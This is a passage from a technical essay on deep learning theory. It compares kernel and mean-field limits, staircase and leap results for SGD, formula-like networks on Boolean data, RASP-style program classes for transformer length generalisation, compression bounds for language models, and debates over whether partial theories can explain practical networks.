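By contrast, Mohamadi and colleagues prove that about p^(5/3) pairs, up to constants and logarithms, are enough for networks that fit the data with a large margin relative to their largest weight. But p² and p^(5/3) differ only by a polynomial factor, so modular addition does not separate the two limits by the standard of "comparable data" used for matches, though it does show a difference in mechanism and a large practical difference in accuracy. The kernel result also applies to squared error, and a similar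 bound on the share of wrong answers is still an open problem.

Grokking looks like a late move out of the kernel regime. Mohamadi and colleagues found that the network's tangent kernel barely changed until the network had fitted the training data, and then changed far more. Smaller starting weights removed the delay before the network generalised, but slowed training. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) analysed how training and test loss depend on the size of the weights. Guided by this analysis, they likewise eliminated grokking on algorithmic data and produced it on images, text and molecules.

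Bayesian and gradient-trained networks agree only approximately. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), one-layer transformers learn three to eight frequencies, simple fully connected networks learn all of them, and changing the training settings can produce different circuits. Dmitry and Lauren acknowledge that the mean-field solution and Nanda's transformer use different, though related, versions of the trigonometric method. There is also less theory for gradient training. For a simplified network, He and colleagues prove that the frequencies within each neuron compete, and the one with the best combination of initial size and phase wins. According to *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026), it is still not fully understood why gradient training produces these waves.

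### Is the class simpler than the networks?

By the counting formula's measure, "whatever a small network can compute" is a far simpler class than whatever a wide network can compute, even though both are defined in terms of networks. A network with 30 inputs and two hidden layers of 20 neurons has 1,060 weights. At 16 bits each, the formula requires about 118,000 examples for an error of 0.1 with 95% probability. With a million neurons in each hidden layer, it would require over 100 trillion examples. The theorem's bounds are larger than 118,000, but they do not depend on the wide network's width either.

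The definition also refers to what small networks can compute, not to what any network learns, so the match could have failed. It does fail in the kernel limit, because small networks can compute parities that the kernel cannot learn efficiently. Under mean-field scaling, the theorem rules out both this failure and the opposite one, in which infinitely many neurons learn functions that no small network can compute.

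The objection is stronger for small networks. If a Bayesian network is already small, the counting formula largely explains why it generalises, and the theorem adds little. Even for wide networks, the class is of limited help with a new problem, because applying it requires finding a small network for the target or proving that none exists, and such proofs are notoriously difficult. The theorem explains why extra width does no harm, but not why so many useful functions can be represented by small networks.

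Vaintrob and Hänni think the main benefit is being able to study one distribution of neurons instead of a separate network at every width. Modular addition supports this, since Rubin and colleagues reduced the behaviour of a thousand neurons to an equation for the single unknown a. By the theorem, such a solution does not require infinitely many neurons, because some small network gives nearly the same output on every input. The theorem does not show that training a small network will find that solution. Dmitry and Lauren point out that no real network is wide enough, relative to its data, for the proofs of either limit to apply. They think modular addition follows the mean-field limit and recognising MNIST digits is closer to the kernel limit, so researchers have to work out which limit applies to each task.

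## Which classes match small networks trained step by step?

Vaintrob and Hänni's theorem is about Bayesian sampling, but engineers train networks with SGD. For two-layer networks on strings of bits, theorists can analyse the training itself. One result matches networks that see each example only once to staircase functions, whose terms build on one another. Another matches networks whose first-layer weights are all −1, 0 or 1 to short logical formulas. The two classes differ in which functions count as easy, largely because the training methods differ.

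### Terms that build on one another

If each bit is +1 or −1, a parity is a product of bits, and every function of the bits is a weighted sum of such products. In *The merged-staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022) compare two targets that depend on three unknown bits out of d:

- x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃
- x₁x₂x₃

Staircase targets and plain products are about equally hard to learn according to the counting formula. With 1,000 input bits, there are 997 million staircase targets and 166 million plain products. The formula therefore gives 237 examples for the staircase and 219 for the product to reach an error of 0.1 with 95% probability. Any fixed kernel needs on the order of d³ examples for either, where d is the number of input bits. SGD can learn the staircase from a number of examples proportional to d, but it cannot learn the product from so few.

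The difference comes from the gradient. Early in training, SGD changes a neuron's weight on bit xᵢ roughly in proportion to the average of y·σ′·xᵢ, where y is the label and σ′ is the slope of the activation function at the neuron's total input. The starting weights are small, so σ′ is nearly constant, and only the weights on bits correlated with the label grow. In the staircase, x₁ is correlated with the label, so its weight grows first. σ′ then depends on x₁, and the term x₁x₂ starts to increase the weight on x₂. The last term then increases the weight on x₃ in the same way.

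When the label is the product x₁x₂x₃, no single bit is correlated with it. The gradient for the weight on x₁ depends on the product of the neuron's weights on x₂ and x₃. Each of these weights starts at about 1/√d, so the gradient is about d times smaller than the one that starts the staircase.

A function has the merged-staircase property if its terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new bit. For example, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ has the property, but x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ does not. Abbe and colleagues study wide two-layer networks with mean-field scaling, trained on fresh examples at every step, and targets that depend on a fixed number of bits. They prove that, with a number of examples proportional to d, these networks can learn almost every function that has the property and no function that lacks it.

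One of the exceptions is the target function x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄. Swapping x₁ with x₂ and x₃ with x₄ leaves it unchanged, and training preserves this symmetry. The network then treats x₁x₃ and x₂x₃ alike, although only x₁x₃ is in the target. Almost any small change to the coefficients removes the problem.

The positive half of the theorem also assumes an unusual training setup. The proof trains the two layers one after the other, and its general version uses a polynomial activation function whose degree is about 17 million for three relevant bits. Other smooth activation functions work under a further technical condition. The requirements are much milder for plain staircases like the one above.

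### The cost of a leap

In *SGD learning on neural networks*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) ask how long the other functions take. They define a function's leap, L, as the largest number of new bits that any term adds, using the order of terms that makes this number as small as possible. In x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇, the terms add one, two and four new bits, so the leap is 4. Their conjecture is that SGD on an ordinary fully connected network needs about

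d^max(L−1, 1)

steps, up to logarithmic factors. Each step uses one fresh example, so this is also the number of examples. The table applies the conjecture to three targets that all contain the product of six bits:

| Target | Leap | Steps of one-pass SGD | Steps if d = 100 | Examples for a fixed kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | d⁵ | 10 billion | at least about d⁶ |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 3 | d² | 10,000 | at least about d⁶ |
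| x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 1 | d | 100 | at least about d⁶ |

Adding easier terms to the target thus makes the hard term much cheaper to learn.

Abbe and colleagues prove a version of this for Gaussian inputs rather than bits, and only for certain targets in which each term contains the previous one and adds a leap of at least 2. They also modify the training, handling the layers separately and keeping the first-layer weights within set limits. For bits, the rate beyond leap 1 remains a conjecture. A lower bound of order d^L on the complexity of learning gives it some support, but the bound applies to learners that receive only noisy correlations with the label, and one-pass SGD is not one of them.

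The experiments used standard SGD. In one, a network with 300 neurons and 100 input bits learned x₁ + x₁⋯x₅ + x₁⋯x₉ + x₁⋯x₁₄. The error stayed flat for long periods and dropped each time the network learned the next group of bits. Learning the groups took on the order of d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps, as the conjecture predicts for leaps of 1, 4, 4 and 5.

The conjecture excludes Abbe and Sandon's hand-built networks by requiring random starting weights that favour no direction. The distribution of those weights may still matter. Abbe and colleagues cite a result that SGD can efficiently learn the parity of all input bits from random +1 or −1 starting weights, but this may not hold for Gaussian weights. The number of relevant bits also has to stay fixed as d grows. Otherwise a target could have a single-bit term for every relevant bit, giving it a leap of 1, and still contain a long parity that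 is hard to fit even after training has identified those bits.

### Using the same examples twice

The assumption that every example is new matters a great deal, since training often reuses the same data many times. Abbe and colleagues conjectured that reuse could reduce the number of examples needed only to about d^max(L/2, 1). Dandi, Troiani and colleagues disproved this conjecture in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024).

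Each input consists of d independent standard Gaussian numbers. In the simplest case, the label depends only on z, the input's component along one unknown direction. Suppose the label is y = z³ − 3z. The average of yz is 3 − 3 = 0, so the label gives SGD no initial signal about the direction. One-pass SGD then needs about d² steps. But the average of y³z is 324, so a learner that could cube the labels would have a strong signal.

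Reusing an example has a similar effect. The first gradient step adds a multiple of the label y times the input to a neuron's weights, so when the same example recurs, the neuron's total input depends on y. The next gradient then contains y·σ′(cy), for some constant c, instead of only a multiple of y, and so includes higher powers of y. This cannot happen with fresh examples, because their labels have not yet affected the weights.

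Dandi and colleagues prove that two steps on the same batch are enough to find the direction for many such targets, using a number of examples proportional to d. In a simulation with d = 5,000 and 15,000 examples, a single ReLU neuron became correlated with the right direction after two steps, but it learned nothing about that direction when each step used a fresh batch.

*Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (Lee, Oko and colleagues, 2024) extended this from finding the direction to achieving a low test error. If the label is any polynomial in z, about d examples and d steps are enough, up to logarithmic factors. For other functions of z, the paper proves that about d^max(p*−1, 1) of each are enough, where p* is the lowest degree of polynomial in z that is correlated with some function of the label. Without reusing examples, the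 exponent depends on the lowest degree correlated with the label itself, which can be arbitrarily larger. The proof applies to networks whose layers are trained separately and whose activation functions are specially chosen, but *Repetita Iuvant* (2024) reports a similar effect in standard training over several passes.

This mechanism doesn't help a network learn x₁x₂x₃. Flipping the signs of both x₁ and x₂ leaves the label unchanged, so no function of the label can be correlated with x₁. Dandi and colleagues show that, with Gaussian inputs, the network can't learn this target in any fixed number of steps with a batch size of order d.

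The leap can nevertheless be misleading for other functions of bits. Consider

y = x₁x₂x₃x₄ (1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄).

When multiplied out, this function has only terms with three or four bits, so its leap is 3. But y² is (1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)², which is correlated with each of the four bits. If the Gaussian results carry over, reusing examples should reveal these bits with far fewer of them than one-pass SGD needs. Dandi and colleagues do not think the Gaussian assumption is crucial. They also expect that even a single pass through real data can act like reuse, because real datasets contain many similar examples.

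Reuse has limits when the target combines many features. *Learning sum of diverse features* (2024) studies sums of M polynomials, each applied to the input along its own direction, where M grows as a power of the input dimension d. For statistical-query learners, learning the sum is harder than learning the M parts separately, and the number of examples needed can grow as an arbitrarily high power of d.

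### Networks that are logical formulas

*Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data* (Mingard, Seier and colleagues, 2025) studies a network simple enough to read as a formula. The bits are now 0 or 1, every first-layer weight is −1, 0 or 1, and each neuron's bias is 1 minus the number of its positive weights. A neuron for "x₁ and not x₂" has weights 1 and −1 and bias 0. Its total is 1 on the input 10, 0 on the inputs 00 and 11, and −1 on the input 01, so after the ReLU its output is positive only on 10. In general, a neuron's total is 1 minus the number of conditions that the input violates.

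Each neuron thus computes an AND of bits and negated bits, and the output computes the OR of the neurons, possibly negated. An OR of ANDs is a disjunctive normal form (DNF), and each bit or negated bit in it is a literal. Every nonzero first-layer weight corresponds to one literal, so the smallest possible sum of squared first-layer weights for a function is exactly the number of literals in its shortest DNF. Musat's link between small weights and short programs holds only in a limit. The parity of k bits needs 2^(k−1) ANDs of k literals each, or 12 literals for three bits, 32 for four and 448 for seven.

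Mingard's thesis starts with random weights. For four bits and eight hidden neurons, the parity of all the bits requires all eight ANDs, so each of the 32 weights has to be right. The ANDs can appear in any order, so the probability is 8!/3³², or about 2 in 100 billion. The average probability for the 65,536 functions of four bits is about 700,000 times higher. The constant functions are the most common.

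Formula length does not fully determine how often random weights produce a function. A function that outputs 1 on one of the 16 inputs needs four literals, as does the parity of two bits, but the parity appears far less often. The bias towards constant functions also becomes extreme in larger networks. For seven bits and 128 hidden neurons, Mingard's bounds imply that at least 93% of random networks give the same output on every input.

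### What the formula networks learn

Networks of this larger size had to learn functions of seven bits from 16, 32, 64 or 96 of the 128 possible inputs. Ordinary SGD can't change weights that have only three possible values, so Mingard and colleagues used a random search. Each step proposes a change to the weights, which is always accepted if the loss plus any weight penalty falls. Otherwise, the change is accepted with a probability that shrinks as the increase grows. If the search runs for long enough, it samples networks from the Bayesian posterior.

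Weight decay of strength λ multiplies each function's probability by about e^(−λK), where K is the number of literals in the function's shortest DNF. This approximation counts only the smallest network for each function.

Without weight decay, the search eventually learned parities of up to four bits, though it reached only 89% test accuracy on the four-bit parity. With weight decay of λ = 0.01, it reached 100% on that parity, and the weights encoded the eight ANDs of the shortest formula. Weight decay also gave perfect accuracy on a function that copies one bit, from 64 examples. Weight decay did not help with parities of more than four bits, and accuracy never rose above chance for six or seven bits.

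For the parity of all seven bits, more data made the test accuracy worse. Mingard explains this using the parity of four bits. If the training set is the eight inputs that begin with 0, the shortest formula that fits them is the parity of the other three bits, which has 12 literals, compared with 32 for the parity of all four. This formula ignores the first bit, so it is wrong on all eight inputs that begin with 1. A learner biased towards short formulas can therefore do worse than guessing when the target requires a long one.

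Mingard and colleagues also compared the random search with an exhaustive search that always returns the smallest network fitting the data. With weight decay, the two had similar accuracy on parities of up to four bits. A greedy method that changes one weight at a time gave learning curves like those of the random search.

### Why the two classes disagree

The definitions of leap and formula length give the following values for some simple functions:

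| Function | Leap | Literals in the shortest DNF |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of one bit | 1 | 1 |
| AND of seven bits | 1 | 7 |
| Majority of seven bits | 1 | 140 |
| Parity of three bits | 3 | 12 |
| Parity of four bits | 4 | 32 |

The majority function is among the easiest by leap, but by formula length it is much harder than the parity of four bits. One-pass SGD has to find the relevant bits among many irrelevant ones, and it helps that a majority vote is correlated with each of its bits, however long its formula. The random search can find a parity without any such correlation, if enough of the networks that fit the data compute it. The settings also differ in size. Abbe and colleagues let the number of input bits grow without limit, whereas a formula network that can express every function of n bits needs 2^(n−1) neurons, or more than 500 trillion for 50 bits.

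For one-pass training with about d examples, the staircase class meets the first two requirements, because the theorem shows both what the networks learn and where they fail, apart from the exceptional cases. The class is also simple, and it is defined by the target's terms, without reference to the network. But its boundary is finer than the polynomial standard for comparable data, since a leap of 2 should require only a logarithmic factor more examples, and any fixed leap keeps the number of examples polynomial. With reused data, the class no longer meets the requirement about failures, at least for Gaussian inputs, because networks can then learn some targets from about d examples that would need more under the one-pass theory.

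The evidence that formula networks match short DNFs comes only from experiments on functions of seven bits, where the networks and the shortest-formula rule succeed on the same short parities and fail on the same long ones. The class is simple when there are many input bits. For 1,000 bits and a formula of 32 literals, the counting formula requires about 2,700 examples. For seven bits it requires about 1,100, but only 128 inputs exist, so the counting formula can't explain the accuracy in the experiments. Finding the shortest formula is also NP-hard in general.

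DNFs are an old idea in logic, defined independently of these results. But the exact link to weight size holds because Mingard and colleagues designed their network that way, and ordinary networks may not work like this. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) offers some evidence from networks trained on functions built from clauses. When there were few clauses, nearly all hidden neurons with a positive output weight had a negative bias, which a neuron needs to respond only when several bits are all 1. This pattern weakened at around 15 to 20 clauses for every hidden-layer size tested, but the larger networks remained accurate with more clauses, so a negative bias seems helpful but not essential.

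## Do separate matches add up to an explanation of the networks in use?

The matches so far apply to networks that are infinitely wide, have only two layers or have first-layer weights limited to −1, 0 and 1. Language models, which are transformers of finite width with dozens of layers, fit none of these descriptions, and nobody has proved that a simple class matches them. The closest result is that whether a task has a short program in a particular programming language predicts whether small transformers can handle longer inputs than they were trained on. Researchers disagree about whether partial results like these can explain the networks in use.

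### Programs that suit a transformer

A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, such as words, digits or letters. In each layer, every position gathers information from earlier positions, a step called attention, and then processes it. The same weights apply at every position, so one network can in principle handle inputs of any length. But it has a fixed number of layers, so in a single pass it can't run a loop that takes more steps for longer inputs.

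In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) use a small programming language, RASP-L, to describe what this design makes easy. RASP-L programs have no loops or branches. Each line either applies an operation to every token separately or lets each position select earlier positions and combine their values. Numbers are small integers. A program can compare two positions or step to the next one, but it can't do other arithmetic on positions, such as halving them.

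They conjecture that a transformer is likely to handle longer inputs than it trained on if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. The training data must also be varied enough to rule out shorter programs that work only on the training lengths. They base the conjecture on a toy model in which a transformer learns the shortest RASP-L program that fits its training data.

Longer inputs are a harder test than new examples from the same source. The guarantees for small classes assume that old and new examples come from one distribution, so they do not apply to an input longer than any in training. A network can therefore generalise well in the ordinary sense and still fail this test. Zhou and colleagues trained transformers from random weights on seven tasks:

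| Task | Short RASP-L program? | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | Yes | Near-perfect at length 100 after training up to 50 |
| Find the most frequent symbol | Yes | Median accuracy of 50% at length 60 after training up to 10 |
| Copy a sequence without repeats | Yes | Perfect at length 50 after training up to 40 |
| Sort numbers | Yes | Strong at length 50 after training up to 35 |
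| Copy a sequence of two repeating symbols | No | Failed |
| Add decimal numbers | No | No better than chance with 5 or more extra tokens |
| Parity | No | No better than chance with 5 or more extra tokens |

The two copying tasks show why the programs matter. If no symbol repeats, the network can search the original sequence for the symbol it has just written and copy the one after it. If there are only two symbols, each occurs many times, so the network has to keep track of exact positions.

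Zhou and colleagues also used the conjecture to make hard tasks easier. For addition, they labelled matching digits with letters and had the network write the answer from the last digit to the first, so that each carry depended only on what it had just written. When tested on sums with the longest possible chain of carries, most networks trained on more than 40 digits added 50-digit numbers perfectly. With the digits in the usual order, networks failed on these sums until the training data included many long carries. For parity, they had the network write down the running result after each 1. All networks trained on inputs of up to 40 bits then solved 50-bit inputs perfectly.

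Written steps do not always help. Zhou and colleagues added steps to the task of finding the most frequent symbol, and accuracy fell. The steps look natural to a person but require a more complicated RASP-L program.

Another experiment suggests that this preference for certain programs is specific to transformers. The task was to compute the AND of 20 bits, but the last five bits were always 1 in training. A learner that prefers polynomials of low degree would ignore those five bits. The transformer, however, was right on every test in which the only 0 was among them. A one-line RASP-L program is also right on these tests, because it searches for a 0 anywhere in the input. Zhou and colleagues report that ordinary fully connected networks do not behave this way.

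### From a conjecture to a theorem

Zhou and colleagues never fully formalised RASP-L, so it was hard to prove that a task has no short RASP-L program. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses a more precise language, C-RASP, whose main operation is counting. For example, a C-RASP program can check whether brackets balance by counting the opening and closing brackets up to each position. The brackets balance if the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones and the final totals are equal.

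Huang and colleagues proved that no C-RASP program can compute parity. C-RASP programs also can't copy arbitrary strings or add long numbers, because counts preserve little of the input. A count up to 1,000 takes about 10 bits to store, but copying a string of 1,000 random bits requires keeping all 1,000.

Their main theorem is about an idealised learner. For each length n, the learner picks from the transformers that have room for n tokens and give the right answer on every input of up to n/2 tokens, choosing one whose complexity penalty is almost as small as possible. The penalty increases with depth, numerical precision, the size of the weights and the strength of attention between distant positions. If a C-RASP program computes the target, the chosen transformer also gives the right answer on every input of up to n tokens, for all sufficiently large n.

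In the proof, the penalty leaves only finitely many algorithms that the transformers could be running. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake on some input of finite length, so once the training inputs are long enough, only correct ones remain. The theorem doesn't cover SGD or training on a sample of the possible inputs, and it doesn't specify how long the training inputs must be.

Huang and colleagues tested the prediction on transformers trained in the ordinary way. They trained the networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested generalisation on inputs of 101 to 150. On eight algorithmic tasks, the transformers generalised when a C-RASP program was available and failed when one was not. Huang and colleagues also tested 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise. They found programs for 13 of these and proved that the other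 four have none. The transformers generalised on the 13 and failed on the other four. One weakness is that Huang and colleagues chose the training settings by checking performance on inputs of up to 100 tokens, which includes lengths beyond those used in training.

LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one token at a time, also do well on these 17 languages. C-RASP is therefore a candidate class for transformers, but not for networks in general.

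*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) extended the experiments by training transformers on strings of up to 200 symbols and testing them on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed high on languages with a C-RASP program, but on the others it fell as the strings got longer. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes C-RASP as the standard formalism for studying such transformers and develops the theory with an extended version, C\*-RASP. The guarantees for both C-RASP and C\*-RASP still rely on idealised learners.

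### How much data is enough?

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no algorithm can compute a sufficient length for the training inputs from the size of the C-RASP program, even for programs with only two levels of counting.

The proof uses equations in whole numbers. For any such equation, there is a C-RASP program that accepts a string only if the number of times each letter appears gives a solution, so the program rejects every string if the equation has no solution. If someone could compute a sufficient training length, they could find out whether the equation has a solution by checking all strings up to that length. But mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can decide this for all equations.

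For transformers with fixed numerical precision, as on real hardware, Yang and colleagues found a computable bound on how long the training inputs need to be. Inputs exponentially long in the size of the program are enough, and in the worst case at least one has to be that long. For example, the rules "at least 1,048,576 a's" and "at least 1,048,577 a's" differ only on strings with exactly 1,048,576 a's, although each number takes only about 20 bits to write. These results concern perfect learning in the worst case, so they do not conflict with the experiments, where inputs of 50 tokens were often enough.

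Generalisation to new examples from the same source needs a separate analysis. In *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity*, Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026) adapted the theory of guess-and-check training to transformers. If a narrow transformer can carry out the required C-RASP program, then a wider one whose weights are drawn at random until they fit the data needs a number of examples proportional to its depth times its width. Counting all its weights would instead give depth times width squared.

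Rizvi-Martel and colleagues use the program for balanced brackets as their example, which has seven operations and nine variables. For a transformer with 12 layers, a width of 1,000 and 16-bit weights, their bound requires about 92 million examples for an error of 0.1 with 95% probability, even if we set an unspecified constant in the formula to zero. They call their bounds preliminary, and they did no experiments.

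C-RASP does well on two requirements for a match that many candidates fail. Its definition doesn't refer to trained networks, and it predicts failures as well as successes. But the evidence for both comes mainly from artificial tasks, tested on inputs longer than those used in training. For ordinary generalisation, the theory covers guess-and-check training but not SGD.

The class also describes what a transformer can do in one pass, but language models often write out intermediate steps. The parity experiment shows how much difference these steps can make. A theory of the models in use would have to explain which steps they learn to write.

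### What the bounds for language models certify

Code-length bounds apply to any trained network with a short enough description, including a language model. The main difficulty for language models is that the words in a text are not independent examples. Lotfi and colleagues, whose bound for CIFAR-10 Wilson cites, first treated each document as one example instead. Later work treats each token as an example and compares the model's loss on it with the loss expected given the preceding tokens. These differences average out even though the tokens depend on one another, and the earlier formula for the error still holds with n as the number of tokens.

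A model with a billion weights might train on 20 billion tokens, a common ratio. If it can be stored in four bits per weight, K is 4 billion bits and the square-root term is 0.26, so its error in guessing the next token is at most about 26 percentage points above its training error. With two bits per weight, the term falls to 0.19. A model ten times larger that trains on ten times as much text has the same bound, because only the ratio of bits to tokens matters.

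Finzi and colleagues showed in 2025 how the bound can still improve with scale. Their version also accounts for how much the loss varies from token to token. In larger models this variation is smaller, and the weights tolerate coarser rounding. Both effects tighten the bound even if the number of tokens per weight stays the same.

The token-level guarantee applies to new next tokens drawn for the contexts in the training text, so it does not directly cover new documents. The main puzzle for language models is also why their loss on unseen text becomes so low after a feasible amount of training, rather than the gap between training and test loss. Many of these models see most of their training text only once, so their loss on each new batch already measures performance on unseen text.

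The bounds leave that question open, for the same reason as in image networks. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, think some account of learning as compression is probably right, but add that it still has to explain how the architecture and training achieve the compression.

### Many small circuits in one network

Vaintrob has proposed a way to connect the theory of very wide networks to large models. A language model may contain many fairly independent mechanisms. One might predict a word from the previous word, another continue a repeated phrase, and another use modular addition to work out days of the week. Each mechanism is a small circuit that takes little data to learn, so the network may be wide enough for the infinite-width theory to describe that circuit, even if it is far too narrow for the theory to describe the whole model.

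The circuits share the network's weights, so they compete for a limited total weight size. Vaintrob argues that each circuit is therefore regularised much more strongly than it would be alone. A network with the standard scaling would behave like a kernel method on a single task. With many circuits, some could instead learn features as if they had mean-field scaling, while others might remain in the kernel regime.

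A rough calculation shows how training on many tasks could have this effect. With 10,000 neurons and the standard scaling, fitting one task through the output weights adds a penalty of only about 1/2, as before, while changing the hidden layer adds 5,000. With 10,000 tasks, each with its own output weights, the output penalties add up to about 5,000. A change in the hidden layer that makes most of these tasks easier to fit can now reduce the output penalties enough to offset its own.

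If the proposal is right, the amount of data needed depends on the circuits, not on the total number of weights. Suppose a network with a billion 16-bit weights computes only 1,000 circuits, each with a description of 1,000 bits. If we ignore the bits needed to say how the circuits combine, the counting formula gives a requirement of about 6.9 million examples for an error of 0.1 with 95% probability. Applying the formula to every weight instead gives about 111 billion examples.

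So far this is a conjecture. Vaintrob mentions a toy problem, removing noise from sparse signals, where one can work out how the circuits regularise one another, but the complete analysis is unpublished. Vaintrob also warns that many circuits together do not behave like a simple combination of the solutions for each one, and that the two regimes can interact within a single mechanism. Like Vaintrob and Hänni's theorem, the theory is clearest for Bayesian learning.

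Specialised neurons are a further problem, because mean-field theory assumes that many interchangeable neurons do each job and that losing one hardly matters. In a network that is not very wide, a circuit may depend on one neuron or a handful. The unit for dog heads in InceptionV1 could be such a case. Rubin and colleagues have studied how specialisation relates to the different infinite-width limits. Vaintrob expects specialisation to need a separate analysis and does not think the proposal can become a complete theory of finite networks.

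### Are partial laws enough?

Simon and colleagues propose a different way to combine partial results, through a "learning mechanics". This would be a mathematical theory of training that predicts averages and other coarse quantities and that experiments can refute. They do not expect one theorem to cover every network. To keep the account of realistic networks simple, they accept that the theory will probably fail for many small or hand-built ones. Abbe and Sandon's universal networks would be among the exceptions.

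One of their examples is the sharpness of the loss, meaning its largest curvature in any direction. In full-batch gradient descent with learning rate η, sharpness typically rises to about 2/η and then stays near that value. The value 2/η comes from the simple case where the loss is λw²/2 and each step multiplies the weight w by 1 − ηλ. When the curvature λ is above 2/η, this factor is below −1, so w swings back and forth by growing amounts. In real networks, the loss is not exactly quadratic, and the swings push the weights towards flatter regions.

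The most useful example is the maximal update parametrisation, or μP, which comes from the theory of infinitely wide networks. It is a set of rules for changing starting weights and learning rates as a network gets wider. With these rules, the best learning rate stays nearly the same, so developers can find it on a small model and reuse it on a large one. Simon and colleagues call such results "local theories" because they explain one part of training but not the whole model.

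A critic argues in *Quick Paper Review* that Simon and colleagues show more convincingly that some theory will exist than that it will be broad or useful. The critic says researchers have so far mainly used learning mechanics to explain facts they already knew, except for the scaling rules, which toy models or experiments could also have produced. The critic also finds the programme unambitious because it does not aim to identify the algorithm that any particular network has learned.

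Days later, the same critic partly withdrew this judgement in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. Further reading had shown that Greg Yang's *Tensor Programs* papers, which derived μP, built on earlier studies of how signals pass through wide random networks, so μP was not one researcher's isolated success. The critic now sees a tradition that has made cumulative progress and correct predictions, but still finds no established theory of why SGD generalises, why particular architectures work or which features a network will learn.

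The revised view is more convincing. μP shows that an infinite-width limit can make accurate predictions about large transformers, which answers the complaint that such limits are irrelevant to practice. But it predicts which learning rate works best, which does not explain why the trained network is right about new examples. Simon and colleagues themselves list as an open problem whether training minimises some measure of complexity and, if so, whether that measure is program length, circuit size, weight size or something else.

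Vaintrob defends partial theories by comparing them with physics before the Second World War. Physicists could not yet fully explain the sun, but they later developed the same methods into a complete theory. The critic replied that physicists then already knew what the sun was made of and how it produced its energy. Deep learning theory has regularities in its data, such as the way a model's loss falls smoothly as its size and training data grow, but only a rudimentary account of how SGD produces capable systems.

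### The part that belongs to the data

Simon and colleagues report that different architectures often end up with similar abilities. Convolutional networks and transformers perform about equally well on images when they have the same computing power, data and training methods. Image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. If each family of architectures is explained by its own model class, we still need to explain why the families behave so similarly.

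Part of the explanation may be that the classes overlap on natural data. Transformers and LSTMs behave very differently on artificial languages, which researchers can design to distinguish the two. Photographs and ordinary text share many statistical patterns, and several architectures may favour functions that suit these patterns. Simon and colleagues think we need a theory of these patterns as well as a theory of how networks learn them.

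One commenter on the critical review suggests that theorists should look mainly at the data, because sophisticated theories of learning have had so little success with the largest models. The critic answers that a rock can't generalise from any amount of data, so the learner's preferences must matter too. The critic is right, but this doesn't settle how much the data and the preferences each contribute. If several architectures learn the same function from the same photographs, a theory of one architecture's preferences will not explain why they all learn it.

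### Were the classes chosen to fit the results?

A theorist who knows that transformers fail at parity can design a language without parity and then claim that it matches transformers. RASP-L is partly open to this objection, because its designers knew about many of the failures and concede that some of its restrictions may seem contrived. Finding the shortest program for a task is also probably intractable, so a critic could always suspect that the designers would have looked for a different program if a prediction had failed.

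The best reply comes from predictions made after the class was defined. Zhou and colleagues used RASP-L to decide how to rewrite addition and parity, and transformers trained on the rewritten tasks generalised to longer inputs. Huang and colleagues tested C-RASP on 17 languages that one of them had assembled with other researchers in 2020, before C-RASP existed, and proved which ones lay outside it. This evidence is less independent, because the 2020 study had already measured how well transformers do on these languages, though the tests up to length 500 came later. Together, these results are hard to attribute to hindsight alone, but they all concern artificial tasks. For natural language and images, no one has yet named a class in advance and shown that it predicts both the successes and the failures of the networks in use.

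### Do real networks belong to any of the families?

Theorists assume infinite width, bounded activation functions and uniformly random bits because these assumptions make proofs possible. So the boundaries of a family may reflect the methods of proof more than real differences between networks.

Simon and colleagues reply that physics uses limits in the same way. The ideal gas law assumes infinitely many particles, yet it describes real gases well. They suggest that practical networks may likewise be finite approximations to infinite ones, an idea they call the discretisation hypothesis. They say it would be refuted if finite size had a general benefit that nothing else could provide. The hypothesis is still neither precise nor proven. Even if it is true for width, the approximation may be poor where a few specialised neurons do most of the computation.

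Another worry is that real networks fall between the families. The boundary between the kernel regime and feature learning is gradual, and one can move a network across it. Simon and colleagues illustrate this with a network of 200 neurons that learns to imitate a smaller one. With an output multiplier of 0.1, the weights grow and line up with those of the smaller network. With a multiplier of 30, the weights barely move, though the loss also falls. A network between these extremes does not refute either theory, as long as researchers can measure how far it is from each extreme and calculate what difference that makes.

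The regime can also change between stages of training. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that fine-tuning a language model is nearly linear in the weights, as in the kernel regime, whereas pretraining must have changed the hidden layers a great deal. A kernel method might then explain how the model generalises from a small set of fine-tuning examples. But the kernel would come from the pretrained weights, so its measure of similarity would already contain what the model learned in pretraining. Explaining that measure would require a theory of pretraining, and no one has yet found a model class that matches pretraining.
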